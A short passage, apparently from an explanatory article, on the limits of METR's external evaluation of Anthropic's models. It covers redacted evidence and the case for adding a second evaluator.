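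METR's access still depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and METR could assess only what it saw. METR said much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. A second evaluator with the same access might have reached different conclusions. Adding one would let the public test METR's judgment without giving competitors the evidence, though each additional reader could also leak it.
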